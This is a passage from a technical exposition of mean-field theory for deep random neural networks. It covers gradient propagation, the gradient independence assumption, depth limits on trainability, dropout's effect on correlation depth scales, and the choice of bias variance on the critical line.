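Square both sides and average over the random weights. The squared sum contains products of two different weights, W_ji W_ki, which average to zero because the weights are independent and have mean zero. It also contains N squared weights, each with average σ_w²/N, and together they contribute σ_w² times the mean squared error signal of layer l+1. The slope in front contributes E[φ′²]. With q̃^l for the mean square of δ_i^l, the result is

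q̃^l = σ_w² E[φ′(√q^l Z)²] q̃^(l+1) ≈ χ1 q̃^(l+1),

where the last step assumes that the signal variance has settled at q*. The calculation also treats the weights W_ji as independent of the error signals they multiply. That is false, and the reasons why it does little harm come later.

If neighbouring layers have different widths, the right-hand side gains a factor N_(l+1)/N_l, which is the conflict between inputs and outputs that the Glorot rule tries to balance. At constant width the solution is

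q̃^l = χ1^(L−l) q̃^L.

Schoenholz and colleagues write the mean squared gradient as an exponential in the distance from the output, with depth scale ξ_∇ = −1/ln χ1. In the ordered phase ξ_∇ is positive and gradients vanish, and in the chaotic phase it is negative and they explode. On the critical line ξ_∇ is infinite, and the mean squared gradient is the same at every depth. Changing a weight in layer l disturbs that layer's pre-activations. In the ordered phase the later layers shrink the disturbance, so the loss barely changes. In the chaotic phase they amplify it.

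The signal variance settles at q* for a wide range of settings, but the backward recursion is linear in δ and has no stable nonzero value. Any departure of χ1 from 1 therefore compounds through every layer.

A weight's gradient is an error signal times an activation, so its mean square is q̃^l times E[φ²]. Since E[φ²] settles within a few layers, the mean square gradient then changes exponentially with depth at the same rate as q̃^l.

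In the erf network with bias variance 0.035, χ1 is 0.89 at σ_w² = 1.2, so over 100 layers the squared gradient norm falls by a factor of about 10⁵ and the norm by a factor of about 300. At σ_w² = 2, χ1 is 1.08, and over the same distance the squared norm grows about 2,000-fold and the norm about 45-fold. At σ_w² = 1.603, on the critical line, both stay the same.

These figures assume that the signal's variance has already settled. In the first setting, an input variance of 1 takes several layers to fall to 0.26. Until then, more neurons sit on the flat parts of erf, so the first layer's factor is 0.59 instead of 0.89. Over all these layers, the effect shrinks the squared gradient by a further factor of about 2.4, however deep the network is.

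The end of the tanh critical line, at (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0), is again a special case. The signal variance q falls there as 1/(2l), and for small q the factor E[φ′²] is about 1 − 2q, or 1 − 1/l at layer l. Multiplying these factors from the output down to layer l gives about l/L, so the squared error signal declines only linearly toward the input. The weight gradients hardly vary across layers, because their mean square is roughly l/L times the mean squared activation, 1/(2l), which is 1/(2L) in every layer.

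### The Jacobian

The same number appears in both directions because the forward and backward passes use the same matrices. Let J be the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the last layer with respect to the input. It is a product with one factor DW per layer, where W is the weight matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the slopes φ′. A small displacement ε of the input becomes Jε at the output, and an error signal δ at the output becomes Jᵀδ at the input. J and Jᵀ have the same singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its principal directions. If J is square, the mean of the squared singular values is the average factor by which either matrix multiplies the squared length of a randomly oriented vector.

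The mean squared singular value of the Jacobian is χ1 for one layer with a settled signal and χ1^L for a network of L such layers, as *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry* (2017) explains. When χ1 is below 1, the Jacobian shrinks with depth, so gradients vanish and inputs merge. When χ1 is above 1, it grows, so gradients explode and inputs diverge. Even when the mean is 1, a few singular values can be large and the rest tiny, so the full spectrum matters too.

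### Gradients of two inputs

Training adds up gradients from many examples, so it also matters whether two examples ask for similar changes to the weights. Let q̃_ab^l be the average of δ_i^l(a) δ_i^l(b), the covariance of the error signals for inputs a and b. The argument for a single input carries over, with the product of two slopes in place of one squared slope:

q̃_ab^l = σ_w² E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)] q̃_ab^(l+1),

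where u₁ and u₂ are Gaussians with the correlation that the two signals have at layer l. The factor is f′(c^l), the slope of the correlation map. Once the correlation has reached its limit c*, this slope is e^(−1/ξ_c), and the covariance decays with the depth scale ξ_c that Schoenholz and colleagues had found for the forward pass.

In the ordered phase c* is 1, so the covariance between the gradients for different inputs is multiplied by χ1 at each layer, as are the squared gradients. The gradients therefore stay aligned as they shrink toward zero.

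In the chaotic phase, the squared gradient and the covariance between two inputs' gradients change at different rates. In the erf network with σ_w² = 2, for two inputs at the limiting correlation of 0.53, each layer back multiplies the squared gradient by 1.08 and the covariance by 0.94. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients therefore falls by about 13% per layer and halves every five layers. After 100 layers, the gradients in the lowest layers are large but nearly orthogonal, so updating those layers on one example does not help with the other.

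On the critical line, the covariance factor tends to 1 as the correlation does, so the covariance declines more slowly than any exponential. In the critical erf network, the pair of inputs whose correlation was still 0.13 below 1 at layer 50 has a covariance factor of 0.97 at that layer.

### Weights used twice

The backward recursion averages W_ji separately from the error signal δ_j^(l+1), but that signal contains the slope φ′(z_j^(l+1)), and W_ji is one of the weights that produced z_j^(l+1) in the forward pass. Schoenholz and colleagues assumed that the backward weights were independent of the forward ones, and compared this to feedback alignment, a training method that sends errors back through fixed random weights. Yang (2019), in *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing*, calls this the gradient independence assumption, under which a fresh random copy replaces each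 transposed weight matrix in backpropagation.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, say that the assumption is "of course not true". But they also point out that the forward sum into neuron j and the backward sum into neuron i share only the weight W_ji, so the resulting correlation is of order 1/N.

That is not yet a justification, because a backward sum has N terms, and N correlations of size 1/N can add up to something that does not vanish. *Tensor Programs II* (Yang, 2020) constructs a network where this happens. Its first layer outputs a vector of ones. The second multiplies this vector by a random matrix W with σ_w² = 1 and squares each entry, and the network outputs the average of the squares. Up to a constant factor, the gradient with respect to the first layer's output is 2WᵀW applied to the vector of ones. If Wᵀ were independent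 of W, each entry of the gradient would have mean 0 and variance 4. The mean is actually 2, because each diagonal entry of WᵀW is a sum of N squared weights and is close to 1. The mean squared gradient is therefore 8 instead of 4.

If a weighted sum replaces the plain average, and its weights v_j are random with mean zero, each term that used to push the gradient upwards is multiplied by a v_j, and the shift averages out. Yang proves that the assumption gives the right answer in the limit of infinite width whenever the output weights are drawn independently of all other parameters, with mean zero, and used nowhere else. This condition concerns only the output layer, although the assumption is about the hidden layers. For fully connected networks, the 2019 paper establishes both the recursion for gradient covariances and the calculation of the Jacobian's singular values, provided that the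 slope of φ grows no faster than a polynomial. All sigmoidal functions meet this condition because their slopes are bounded. *Tensor Programs III* (2020) contains a second proof.

The proofs use the fact that the forward pass fixes a Gaussian matrix W only in its action on x, the activations of the layer below. In every direction perpendicular to x, W is as random as before. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) uses this to split the backward signal Wᵀδ into a fresh Gaussian vector perpendicular to x and a component along x that depends on how far δ overlaps with Wx. When δ starts from random output weights, the overlap is no larger than chance and is negligible when spread over N neurons. In Yang's counterexample, δ is 2Wx, so the overlap is complete.

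Averaged outputs are common in image networks, and Yang gives global mean pooling as a case in which the assumption fails. The failure affects sigmoidal functions less than the square function. With an averaged output, the integration rule for Gaussians gives a shift just below the top layer of σ_w² E[φ″] times the neuron's activation. For tanh, erf, hard tanh and the logistic function, φ″ is odd, so E[φ″] and that shift are both zero.

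Yang's theorem holds for a fixed number of layers as the width grows, so it does not by itself cover a network whose depth is comparable to its width. Seleznova and Kutyniok examined that case for ReLU networks without biases. The average growth of the squared gradient over many layers exactly matched what the assumption predicts. But the average product of the gradient's growth and the activations' growth over the same layers exceeded the product of their averages by a factor of about 1 + 1/N per layer, where N is the width. This compounds to about e when depth equals width.

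The theorem also covers only random weights. Yao and colleagues studied residual networks, in which each layer adds a small update to a running signal. Before training, replacing the backward weights with independent copies produced a mean squared change of order 1/N in each gradient entry, uniformly in depth. After gradient descent had updated the weights, the forward and backward passes were correlated even at infinite width.

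Caesar avoids the assumption, but only for the size of the gradient. A Gaussian matrix and its transpose stretch random vectors by the same factors, so if the error signal at the output is randomly oriented, the squared gradient has exactly the same distribution over random networks as a small squared distance between inputs, at any width. Caesar passed both kinds of signal through the same 400-layer tanh networks, and their average logarithmic growth rates agreed to within one percent at every width from 16 to 256. For MNIST images, the gradient of the cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, grew at the same rate within the error, although it is not constructed to be randomly oriented.

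### Measurements in deep random networks

Schoenholz and colleagues tested the recursion well before these proofs. They built random tanh networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons, computed the cross-entropy loss on MNIST, and recorded the squared norm of the weight gradient in every layer for weight variances from 1 to 4. The norm changed exponentially with depth over many orders of magnitude, shrinking towards the input in the ordered phase and growing in the chaotic phase. They then fitted an exponential to each curve and compared its depth scale with |1/ln χ1|. The two agreed well except near the critical point, and they attributed the deviations there mainly to the finite size of the networks.

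Deviations should be largest when χ1 is close to 1, because the depth scale is the reciprocal of |ln χ1| and small errors in ln χ1 then change it a great deal. Lowering χ1 from 0.80 to 0.79 shortens the predicted scale from 4.5 layers to 4.2, while lowering it from 0.99 to 0.98 cuts it from 100 layers to 50. Corrections of order 1/N per layer can also accumulate over the 240 layers of a network of width 300. In a single network of finite width, the typical gradient shrinks slowly even where the average over networks does not.

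The prediction also holds in convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (2018) reports gradients in random networks with 100 layers and 2,000 channels, the convolutional counterpart of width. With the bias variance at 0.05, raising the weight variance from 1.0 to 4.25 changed the gradients from exponentially vanishing to exponentially exploding. The measured gradients closely matched the mean-field curves.

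## Why propagation should decide whether a network can be trained

A random network loses the differences between its inputs deep in the ordered phase and their similarities deep in the chaotic phase. From this behavior of untrained networks, Schoenholz and colleagues hypothesized that a network will learn only if its depth L is not much larger than the depth scale ξ_c. The hypothesis needs an argument, because gradient descent changes the weights and might in principle fix a network that starts out useless.

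### From lost signals to failed training

In an ordered network many times deeper than ξ_c, a handwritten 3 and a handwritten 8 produce almost the same pre-activations at the top layer, so the output layer has almost no information for telling them apart. In a chaotic network, two slightly different 3s become as unlike each other by the top layer as a 3 and an 8. A large enough network can still learn the right labels for such scattered signals, but what it learns from one 3 does not help it classify the next. In *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks*, Tamai, Okubo and colleagues (2025) describe the two problems as a failure to train in very deep ordered networks and a failure to generalise to new examples in chaotic ones. The forward pass therefore gives a reason to expect failure on the training data itself only in ordered networks.

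Training could repair the lower layers if useful gradients reached them, but in the ordered phase gradients vanish. In the chaotic phase they explode, and similar inputs no longer produce similar gradients. Schoenholz and colleagues think this loss of similarity is especially important, since similar training examples should lead to similar changes in the weights.

The argument also implicitly assumes a limit on training time. The surviving differences and gradients are small but not zero, so repair remains possible. But in an ordered network ten depth scales deep, the gradient norm is e⁵, or about 150, times smaller at the bottom than at the top, so plain gradient descent moves the lowest weights about 150 times more slowly than the highest. The conclusion therefore depends on how many training steps are feasible, and the boundary between trainable and untrainable networks should shift as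 that number grows.

For infinitely wide networks, the neural tangent kernel makes the link between propagation and learning exact. For each pair of inputs, the kernel measures how far a small training step on one input moves the network's output for the other. With suitably scaled weights and small steps, it stays constant during training and determines how the outputs change. If the network represents all inputs alike, the kernel's entries are nearly equal, and every step moves all the outputs together. Combette and colleagues proved that at the end of the tanh critical line, (σ_w², σ_b²) = (1, 0), the kernel becomes exactly proportional to the matrix of output correlations as the depth goes to infinity, so the correlations that remain after the forward pass determine what gradient descent can learn there.

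Schoenholz and colleagues argue that a necessary condition for training a network is that information about the inputs can travel forward through it and information about the gradients can travel back. Elsewhere they write that random networks train "precisely when" information can travel through them, which makes the condition sufficient as well. Their argument does not show that it is sufficient, because a network could carry signals perfectly and still fail to train for other reasons, such as a bad learning rate. A network that trains at a depth many times ξ_c is evidence against necessity, while one that fails to train well within the depth limit is evidence against sufficiency.

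### Six depth scales

To test the hypothesis, they trained tanh networks with 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The bias variance was 0.05 and the weight variance ranged from 1 to 4, with the critical value at about 1.76. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples, and RMSProp, which also divides each weight's step by the recent typical size of its gradient. They mapped the training accuracy after a fixed number of steps against depth and weight variance, and drew multiples of ξ_c over the map.

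The trainable region peaked around the critical value, and networks appeared to train when L ≲ 6ξ_c. At a weight variance of 1, where ξ_c is about 3.6 layers, this limits depth to about 22 layers. Inside the region, networks reached 100% training accuracy, with test accuracies of 98% on MNIST and 55% on CIFAR-10. Schoenholz and colleagues saw no obvious dependence on dataset, optimiser or training time, which ranged from 200 to 14,000 steps in the main comparisons, and concluded that the bound is universal. The bound depends only on φ, the two variances and the depth, not on any property of the data.

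For the erf network with bias variance 0.035, the rule gives these limits:

- at σ_w² = 1.2, where ξ_c = 8.6, about 52 layers;
- at σ_w² = 1.603, on the critical line, no limit;
- at σ_w² = 2, where ξ_c = 17, about 102 layers.

The number six came from the maps, and Schoenholz and colleagues remark that it would be interesting to understand it. After six depth scales, 1−c has shrunk by a factor of e⁶, about 400, but 1−c is proportional to a squared distance, so the distance itself has shrunk only by e³, about 20. In the 52-layer erf network at σ_w² = 1.2, two inputs that start with correlation 0.6 end with pre-activations that differ by 4 or 5% of their length, and an output layer can amplify a difference of that size. This makes a multiple of six plausible but doesn't explain why it is six rather than four or ten.

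RMSProp rescales every weight's step, so small gradients do not slow the lower layers as they do under SGD. Yet the trainable region was not much larger with RMSProp, which suggests that training fails more because the network loses the distinctions between inputs than because the gradients are small.

### A rule that depends on patience

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Mean field theory for deep dropout networks*, repeated the experiment with depths from 10 to 250 and the same ranges of variances. With the original learning rates and 2,000 steps of SGD on MNIST, networks far outside the 6ξ_c curve could still be trained. They noticed the same thing in two of the original maps, for 2,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and 14,000 steps on MNIST. Schoenholz and colleagues had taken the factor of six from a map made after only 200 steps. The boundary moves outward with longer training, as the premise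 about time would lead one to expect, so the factor of six depends on the experiment as much as on the network.

For networks without dropout, Huang and colleagues propose the rule L ≤ 12|ξ_∇|, where |ξ_∇| = 1/|ln χ1| is the depth scale of the gradient's size. In the ordered phase ξ_∇ equals ξ_c, so this doubles the old limit of 6ξ_c. In the chaotic phase, they found that 12ξ_c overestimated the trainable depth while 12|ξ_∇| fitted. In the erf example at σ_w² = 2, their rule allows about 157 layers, compared with 204 for 12ξ_c. So exploding gradients, rather than lost correlations, seem to set the limit in the chaotic phase.

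The learning rate could also have affected the results of Schoenholz and colleagues, who chose it from a grid with tenfold spacing. For SGD they used 10⁻³ up to about 200 layers and 10⁻⁴ beyond, and for RMSProp 10⁻⁵ throughout. Huang and colleagues trained networks of width 400 and depth 50 to 400 on the critical line and counted the steps needed to reach 25% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The count depended only on the product of learning rate and depth L, so the best rate falls as 1/L. A single rate therefore cannot suit every depth from 10 to 200 layers, and some of the failures on the original maps may be due to a poor rate rather than a lost signal.

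### Dropout separates the two depth scales

Without dropout, ξ_c and ξ_∇ become infinite on the same line, so training near that line cannot reveal which one matters. Dropout pulls them apart. It is a training technique against overfitting: at each step it keeps every activation with probability ρ and sets the rest to zero, then divides the survivors by ρ so that the mean stays the same. The pre-activations become

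z_i^l = (1/ρ) Σ_j W_ij^l p_j φ(z_j^(l−1)) + b_i^l,

where the mask p_j is 1 with probability ρ and 0 otherwise. Each example gets its own random mask.

For a single input the mask enters squared. Since p_j² = p_j, its average contributes ρ/ρ² = 1/ρ, and

q^l = (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ(√q^(l−1) Z)²] + σ_b².

To a single input, dropout is nothing more than a larger weight variance, σ_w²/ρ. For two inputs with independent masks, the average of the product p_a p_b is ρ², which the factor 1/ρ² cancels exactly. The covariance therefore obeys the old formula:

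q_ab^l = σ_w² E[φ(u₁)φ(u₂)] + σ_b².

Now send the same image through twice, with different masks, and suppose that the two signals agree perfectly at some layer. Then u₁ = u₂, and dividing the covariance by the settled variance q* of the first recursion gives the correlation one layer later:

c = 1 − h,  h = ((1−ρ)/ρ) σ_w² E[φ(√q* Z)²]/q*.

Because h is positive whenever ρ is below 1, two copies of the same image passed through the network with different masks immediately become less than perfectly correlated, so c = 1 is no longer a fixed point. (With a shared mask, they would lose the same activations and stay identical.) The correlation map now crosses the diagonal at some c* below 1, where its slope is less than 1. ξ_c is therefore finite for every choice of variances, and there is no longer a critical line.

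The mask also enters squared in the backward pass, so the gradient's size depends on a factor per layer of χ1 = (σ_w²/ρ) E[φ′²], which we can still set to 1 by choosing the variances. Gradients then neither vanish nor explode at any depth. If gradient size decided trainability, such a network could be arbitrarily deep, but if ξ_c decides it, the depth has a limit.

That limit is low in the erf example. Holding σ_w²/ρ at 1.603 and σ_b² at 0.035 keeps q* at 0.5 and χ1 at 1.

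| Keep probability ρ | h | c* | ξ_c (layers) | 6ξ_c (layers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite | no limit |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.74 | 16 | 98 |
| 0.98 | 0.019 | 0.65 | 12 | 71 |
| 0.94 | 0.056 | 0.47 | 6.8 | 41 |

If dropout removes one activation in a hundred, the correlation between two passes of the same image falls to 0.74 in deep enough layers. The correlation between any two different images reaches the same value, so a repeated image can no longer be distinguished from a new one by its activations there.

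Schoenholz and colleagues trained tanh networks on MNIST with keep probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.94 and otherwise the same set-up. Even at 0.99, the maximum trainable depth was about 100 layers, and ξ_c predicted the trainable region accurately at all three settings. This is the best evidence in their paper, because the rival explanation, the size of the gradient, leads to a different, incorrect prediction here.

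Huang and colleagues also tested dropout, with keep probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, and found a depth limit of L ≤ 12 min(ξ_c, |ξ_∇|). ξ_c set the limit at smaller weight variances, and |ξ_∇| set it at larger ones. When χ1 = 1, |ξ_∇| is infinite, so ξ_c sets the limit, as in the original experiment.

They disagree with Schoenholz and colleagues about the reason. In their simulations, the product of two inputs' gradients decayed at the rate set by χ1, not at the slower or faster rate associated with ξ_c, and they attributed the difference to the assumption that forward and backward weights are independent. But for nonlinear networks they summed the absolute values of the products, weight by weight. That sum stays large even when two gradients are orthogonal, so it depends on the size of the gradients and cannot show whether they are still aligned.

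#### How fast the limit falls

*Dropout Universality* derives the dependence of ξ_c on the amount of dropout. Write m = 1−c* for the distance of the new steady value from 1. For a smooth activation function, expanding the correlation map f to second order gives

h = ½ f″(1) m² − (χ1−1) m,  f″(1) = σ_w² q* E[φ″(√q* Z)²].

At χ1 = 1 this gives m = √(2h/f″(1)). The slope of the map at c* is then 1 − √(2h f″(1)), and so

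ξ_c ≈ 1/√(2h f″(1)).

Cutting dropout by a factor of four only doubles the depth. The erf table follows this square-root law closely. Between ρ = 0.94 and ρ = 0.99, h falls by a factor of 6 and ξ_c rises by a factor of 2.4, or about √6.

For an activation function with a kink, ξ_c scales differently, as h^(−1/3). Two nearly identical signals can fall on opposite sides of the kink, so that one passes through and the other is clipped. This happens in a share of neurons proportional to √(1−c), and the squared difference in those neurons is proportional to 1−c. The expansion therefore gains a term in m^(3/2), which is larger than the m² term when m is small. The paper's example is ReLU. Hard tanh also has kinks, at ±1, so it should respond to weak dropout differently from tanh and erf, which are also sigmoidal.

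By this formula, dropout is the main limit on depth only if χ1 lies within about √(2h f″(1)) of 1, a margin of 0.07 for the erf network at ρ = 0.99. Further from 1, the distance from the critical line already limits the depth.

Spreading a fixed amount of dropout evenly over the layers loses the most signal at initialisation, the only stage the theory covers. This is because each layer adds an amount proportional to √h to the rate of decay, and the square root is concave. Concentrating the dropout in a few layers loses less, wherever those layers are. A separate argument for putting them near the input is that an early mask disturbs more of the layers above it. In six-layer networks on CIFAR-10, moving a block of three layers with 20% dropout from the input end to the output end raised the mean final test loss from 1.82 to 3.62. This supports the argument about position but not the one about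 decay, which treats all positions alike.

### Failures inside the predicted region

Later experiments gave further reason to doubt that propagation is sufficient. At each of several settings, Caesar trained a hundred tanh networks of width 64 on MNIST for two epochs (passes through the training data), using the best of three learning rates. One setting was σ_w² = 2 without random biases, which lies in the chaotic phase. Networks with 32 layers averaged 93.9% test accuracy there. Those with 96 layers averaged 56.7%, and none of the hundred reached 85% training accuracy.

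The infinite-width formulas give ξ_c ≈ 22 for this setting, so 6ξ_c is about 130 layers. Since |ξ_∇| is about 10, the rule of Huang and colleagues allows about 120. Under both rules, 96 layers should train. But these networks were deeper than they were wide and trained for only two epochs, so the failure may come from the infinite-width approximation or from too few training steps. Both rules are correct for another case in the same experiment. With σ_w² = 1/3, which Caesar lists as the default in the PyTorch library, χ1 cannot exceed 1/3, and the larger of the two depth limits is only 11 layers. At 32 layers these networks scored 11.35%, which is about chance. Networks initialized on the critical line, at a point Caesar chose to suit the depth, reached 95.1% with 32 layers and 89.3% with 96.

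Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains*, found that networks can fail to train even on the critical line. They trained tanh networks of depth and width 300 for 10 epochs on MNIST, with bias variances from 0 to about 0.006. As the bias variance grew, the range of weight variances at which the networks trained became narrower and moved to larger values. At 0.006, the networks failed to train at every weight variance, including the critical one, where ξ_c is infinite.

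They propose a different predictor, the susceptibility, which is the rate at which the steady signal strength √q* changes with the weight variance. It diverges at (1, 0), and with random biases it has a finite peak that shrinks as the bias variance grows. Across bias settings, the position of the peak correlated with the weight variance at which training began to succeed, at 98% on MNIST and 99% on CIFAR-10. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because both quantities move to larger weight variances as the bias variance grows, and so does the critical line. The correlation between the height of the peak and the width of the trainable range is a harder test, and it was 83% on MNIST and 58% on CIFAR-10.

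Their result is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which the bias variance was 0.05, eight times larger, and the trainable region still followed the peak of ξ_c in networks of up to 300 layers. Both groups used tanh and MNIST, so something outside the mean-field description must explain the difference, perhaps the learning rate or the width. Width mattered in the experiments of Ghavasieh and colleagues, who used 300 layers and no random biases. Widening the networks from 200 to 600 neurons increased the range of weight variances that reached 97% training accuracy within 50 epochs.

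Tamai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by calculation, finding that being on the critical line is necessary but not sufficient for good generalisation. On the line, 1−c still falls with depth, as β_q/l after l layers, where the constant β_q depends on φ and the point chosen. The neural tangent kernel depends on the ratio L/β_q. If the ratio is too small, the kernel's entries are all nearly equal and training is slow, as in the ordered phase. If it is too large, the kernel takes one value for an input paired with itself and a third of that value for every pair of different inputs, however similar they are. The network can then fit its training examples, but its prediction for a new input hardly depends on that input.

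The acceptable range of L/β_q depends on how similar the training inputs are, so the criterion depends on the data, which Schoenholz and colleagues had hoped to avoid. The range is also loose, running from about a tenth of one data-dependent threshold to ten times another.

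## Where to sit on the critical line: the analysis of Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau

On the critical line the depth scale ξ_c is infinite, and the correlation between two inputs still rises to 1 with depth, though more slowly than exponentially. The rate depends on the activation function and, for a function like tanh, on where on the line the network starts. Hayou and colleagues began to work out both dependences in 2018, and in 2019 they turned these into a rule for choosing the bias variance from the depth.

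### How fast correlations approach 1

Call g = 1−c the gap between two inputs. On the critical line the correlation map f passes through the point (1, 1) with a slope of exactly 1, so the linear term of its expansion leaves the gap unchanged and the next term decides what happens. For a smooth activation function,

f(1−g) ≈ 1 − g + ½ f″(1) g²,  f″(1) = σ_w² q E[φ″(√q Z)²],

where q is short for the steady signal variance q*. Each layer therefore takes g to g − ½ f″(1) g². In terms of reciprocals, 1/g grows by about ½ f″(1) per layer. On the critical line σ_w² = 1/E[φ′²], so this increment is 1/β_q, with

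β_q = 2 E[φ′²] / (q E[φ″²]).

After l layers, 1/g is about 1/g⁰ + l/β_q, where g⁰ is the initial gap. Once l is much larger than β_q/g⁰, the initial gap has little effect and g is about β_q/l. The proof in the 2019 paper allows φ″ to jump at a few points, so it also covers the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals x for positive inputs and e^x − 1 for negative ones.

ReLU falls outside this argument because its slope jumps at zero, which makes φ″ an infinite spike there. The correlation map of a ReLU network at its critical point has a closed form,

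f(c) = (c arcsin c + √(1−c²))/π + c/2,

and its second derivative, 1/(π√(1−c²)), is infinite at c = 1. Near that point the expansion contains a power of 3/2 instead of a square:

g → g − s g^(3/2),  s = 2√2/(3π) ≈ 0.30.

The extra half power has the same cause as in the dropout calculation for ReLU, neurons for which the two inputs fall on opposite sides of the kink. Now 1/√g is the quantity that grows steadily, by s/2 per layer, so that after many layers

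g ≈ 4/(s² l²) = 9π²/(2l²) ≈ 44/l².

The rate has a visible effect in random ReLU networks drawn at the critical point. Hayou and colleagues noticed that from about 20 layers, the output depended only on the length of the input vector, not its direction. They also proved that in a ReLU network with simple residual connections, the correlation approaches 1 at the same rate of 1/l², up to a constant.

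Saturation at a kink has a similar effect in hard tanh, the one member of the sigmoidal family that is not smooth. The second derivative of its map, which the 2018 paper gives explicitly, leads to a gap of

g ≈ (9π²/(2l²)) · e^(1/q)/σ_w⁴.

The last factor is about 1.3 at q = 1, where hard tanh loses correlations about as fast as ReLU. At q = 0.2 it is about 140, because few neurons reach ±1.

A slow approach is better because two inputs differ at the top of the network only by the gap. The next table follows two inputs that start with correlation 0.6, a gap of 0.4, through three networks on their critical lines. The erf function is again erf(√π x/2), for which β_q = 8(1+πq)/(π²q²).

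| Network | β_q | Gap after 50 layers | Gap after 200 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 0.011 | 0.001 |
| erf, q = 0.5 | 8.3 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| erf, q = 0.104 | 100 | 0.34 | 0.23 |

In all three cases the two inputs would become identical at infinite depth, but at 200 layers they are still well separated in the smooth networks. At that depth, the choice of q matters as much as the choice between ReLU and erf.

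Smoothness alone guarantees little, however, because β_q shrinks as q grows. At q = 10, where σ_w² ≈ 5.7 and σ_b² ≈ 5.6, the erf network has β_q ≈ 0.26, and by the two formulas its gap is larger than ReLU's only after about 170 layers.

### How close the correlation map comes to the identity

If f(c) were equal to c, correlations would never change. Only linear activation functions have this property, and they would make depth pointless. But f can come close to the identity, and the main result of the 2018 paper gives conditions under which it does so as σ_b → 0 along the critical line:

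- φ(0) = 0, φ has a non-zero slope on at least one side of zero, and |φ(x)/x| is bounded;
- every σ_b from 0 up to some positive value has a critical σ_w;
- at these settings the variance map is non-decreasing, and q tends to 0 with σ_b;
- f is convex.

The proof uses the fact that a convex curve touching the diagonal at c = 1 with slope 1 lies furthest above it at c = 0, where the gap is f(0) = σ_b²/q. This ratio is the bias's share of the variance, and it tends to zero because the signal becomes so small that φ is nearly linear and the weights sustain almost all of the variance. Tanh and hard tanh both meet the conditions.

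Hayou and colleagues also used the ratio σ_b²/q to compare tanh and hard tanh, and ranked tanh first. But their formula for the mean square of hard tanh omits a factor of q in its linear part, and once this is corrected, the ranking depends on q. The ratio is smaller when the function is closer to the identity. At q = 0.1 it is about 0.001 for hard tanh and 0.008 for tanh, while at q = 0.57 it is 0.14 for hard tanh and 0.09 for tanh.

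The 2019 paper puts the result in terms of β_q. Its main proposition concerns nonlinear functions with φ(0) = 0 and φ′(0) ≠ 0 whose second derivative is piecewise smooth, under the two monotonicity conditions that also ensure that the line exists. At every point of the critical line with σ_b below σ_max,

- the correlation map lies within 1/β_q of the identity, |f(c) − c| ≤ 1/β_q for all c between 0 and 1;
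- the covariance between the error signals of two inputs, summed over a layer, changes by a relative amount of at most 2/β_q from one layer to the next;
- β_q grows without bound as σ_b → 0.

The first bound follows from Taylor's theorem. The difference f(c) − c equals ½ f″(θ)(1−c)² for some θ between c and 1, and f″(θ) is at most f″(1) = 2/β_q by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The second bound follows from the backward recursion, in which each layer multiplies the covariance of two error signals by f′(c). This factor is at least 1 − 2(1−c)/β_q, so when two inputs are similar, the covariance changes even more slowly than the proposition states. This recursion relies on the gradient independence assumption.

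One layer multiplies the gap by about 1 − g/β_q and the covariance of the error signals by about 1 − 2g/β_q, which is roughly the square of the first factor. Between the top of the network and layer l, the covariance is therefore multiplied by (g^L/g^l)². In a 100-layer erf network with q = 0.5, the gap shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.07, and the covariance at the bottom is about 3% of its value at the top. With q = 0.104 it is about 55%. The squared gradient of a single input stays the same size in both networks, so the larger drop in the first network reflects weaker agreement between the gradients of different examples.

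When the depth is much larger than β_q, the gap is β_q/l, and the factor becomes (l/L)². Its average over all layers is 1/3, which explains the factor of 1/3 that Tamai and colleagues found in the neural tangent kernel.

### The price of a large β_q

As σ_b → 0, β_q grows without bound, but q also tends to zero, with β_q ≈ 1/(2q²) for tanh when q is small. A network with a very large β_q therefore has pre-activations close to zero and nearly linear layers, so the proposition is not in itself a reason to make the bias variance as small as possible.

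Unless φ is linear, q must shrink to zero as f approaches the identity. The 2018 paper contains a lemma for the case in which q stays positive. In the limit, f would have the same slope at c = 0 as at c = 1, which means E[φ′]² = E[φ′²]. Then φ′ would have zero variance, so φ would have to be linear.

To find a compromise, Hayou and colleagues added up the first bound over the layers. Since the correlation moves by at most 1/β_q per layer, it moves by at most L/β_q in a network of depth L. If all pairs of inputs start with a correlation below c and are to stay at least ε away from 1, the bound guarantees this down to a depth of

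L_max = β_q (1 − c − ε).

From this they concluded that choosing σ_b such that β_q ≈ L "appears appropriate".

The bound is far from tight. With β_q = 100, c = 0.6 and ε = 0.1, it guarantees 30 layers, while the map takes about 800 layers to reduce the gap from 0.4 to 0.1. This is because the correlation moves by about g²/β_q per layer, which is much less than 1/β_q for similar inputs. So the proposition correctly gives depth as proportional to β_q, but it does not determine the constant of proportionality.

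A better reason for the rule comes from the formula for the gap. Setting β_q = L in 1/g^L ≈ 1/g⁰ + L/β_q gives

g^L ≈ g⁰/(1 + g⁰),

which does not contain the depth. The rule makes each layer of a deeper network more nearly linear, in such a way that the whole stack distorts similarities by the same amount. For small gaps the distortion is negligible: a pair that starts 0.01 apart ends 0.0099 apart. For the pair with correlation 0.6 the formula predicts a final gap of 0.29, and the full erf map gives 0.30.

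For erf, the rule requires solving the quadratic equation π²L q² = 8(1+πq) for q. The formulas for the critical line then give the weight and bias variances.

| Depth L | q | σ_w² | σ_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.212 | 1.29 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.104 | 1.15 | 0.026 |
| 200 | 0.070 | 1.10 | 0.015 |

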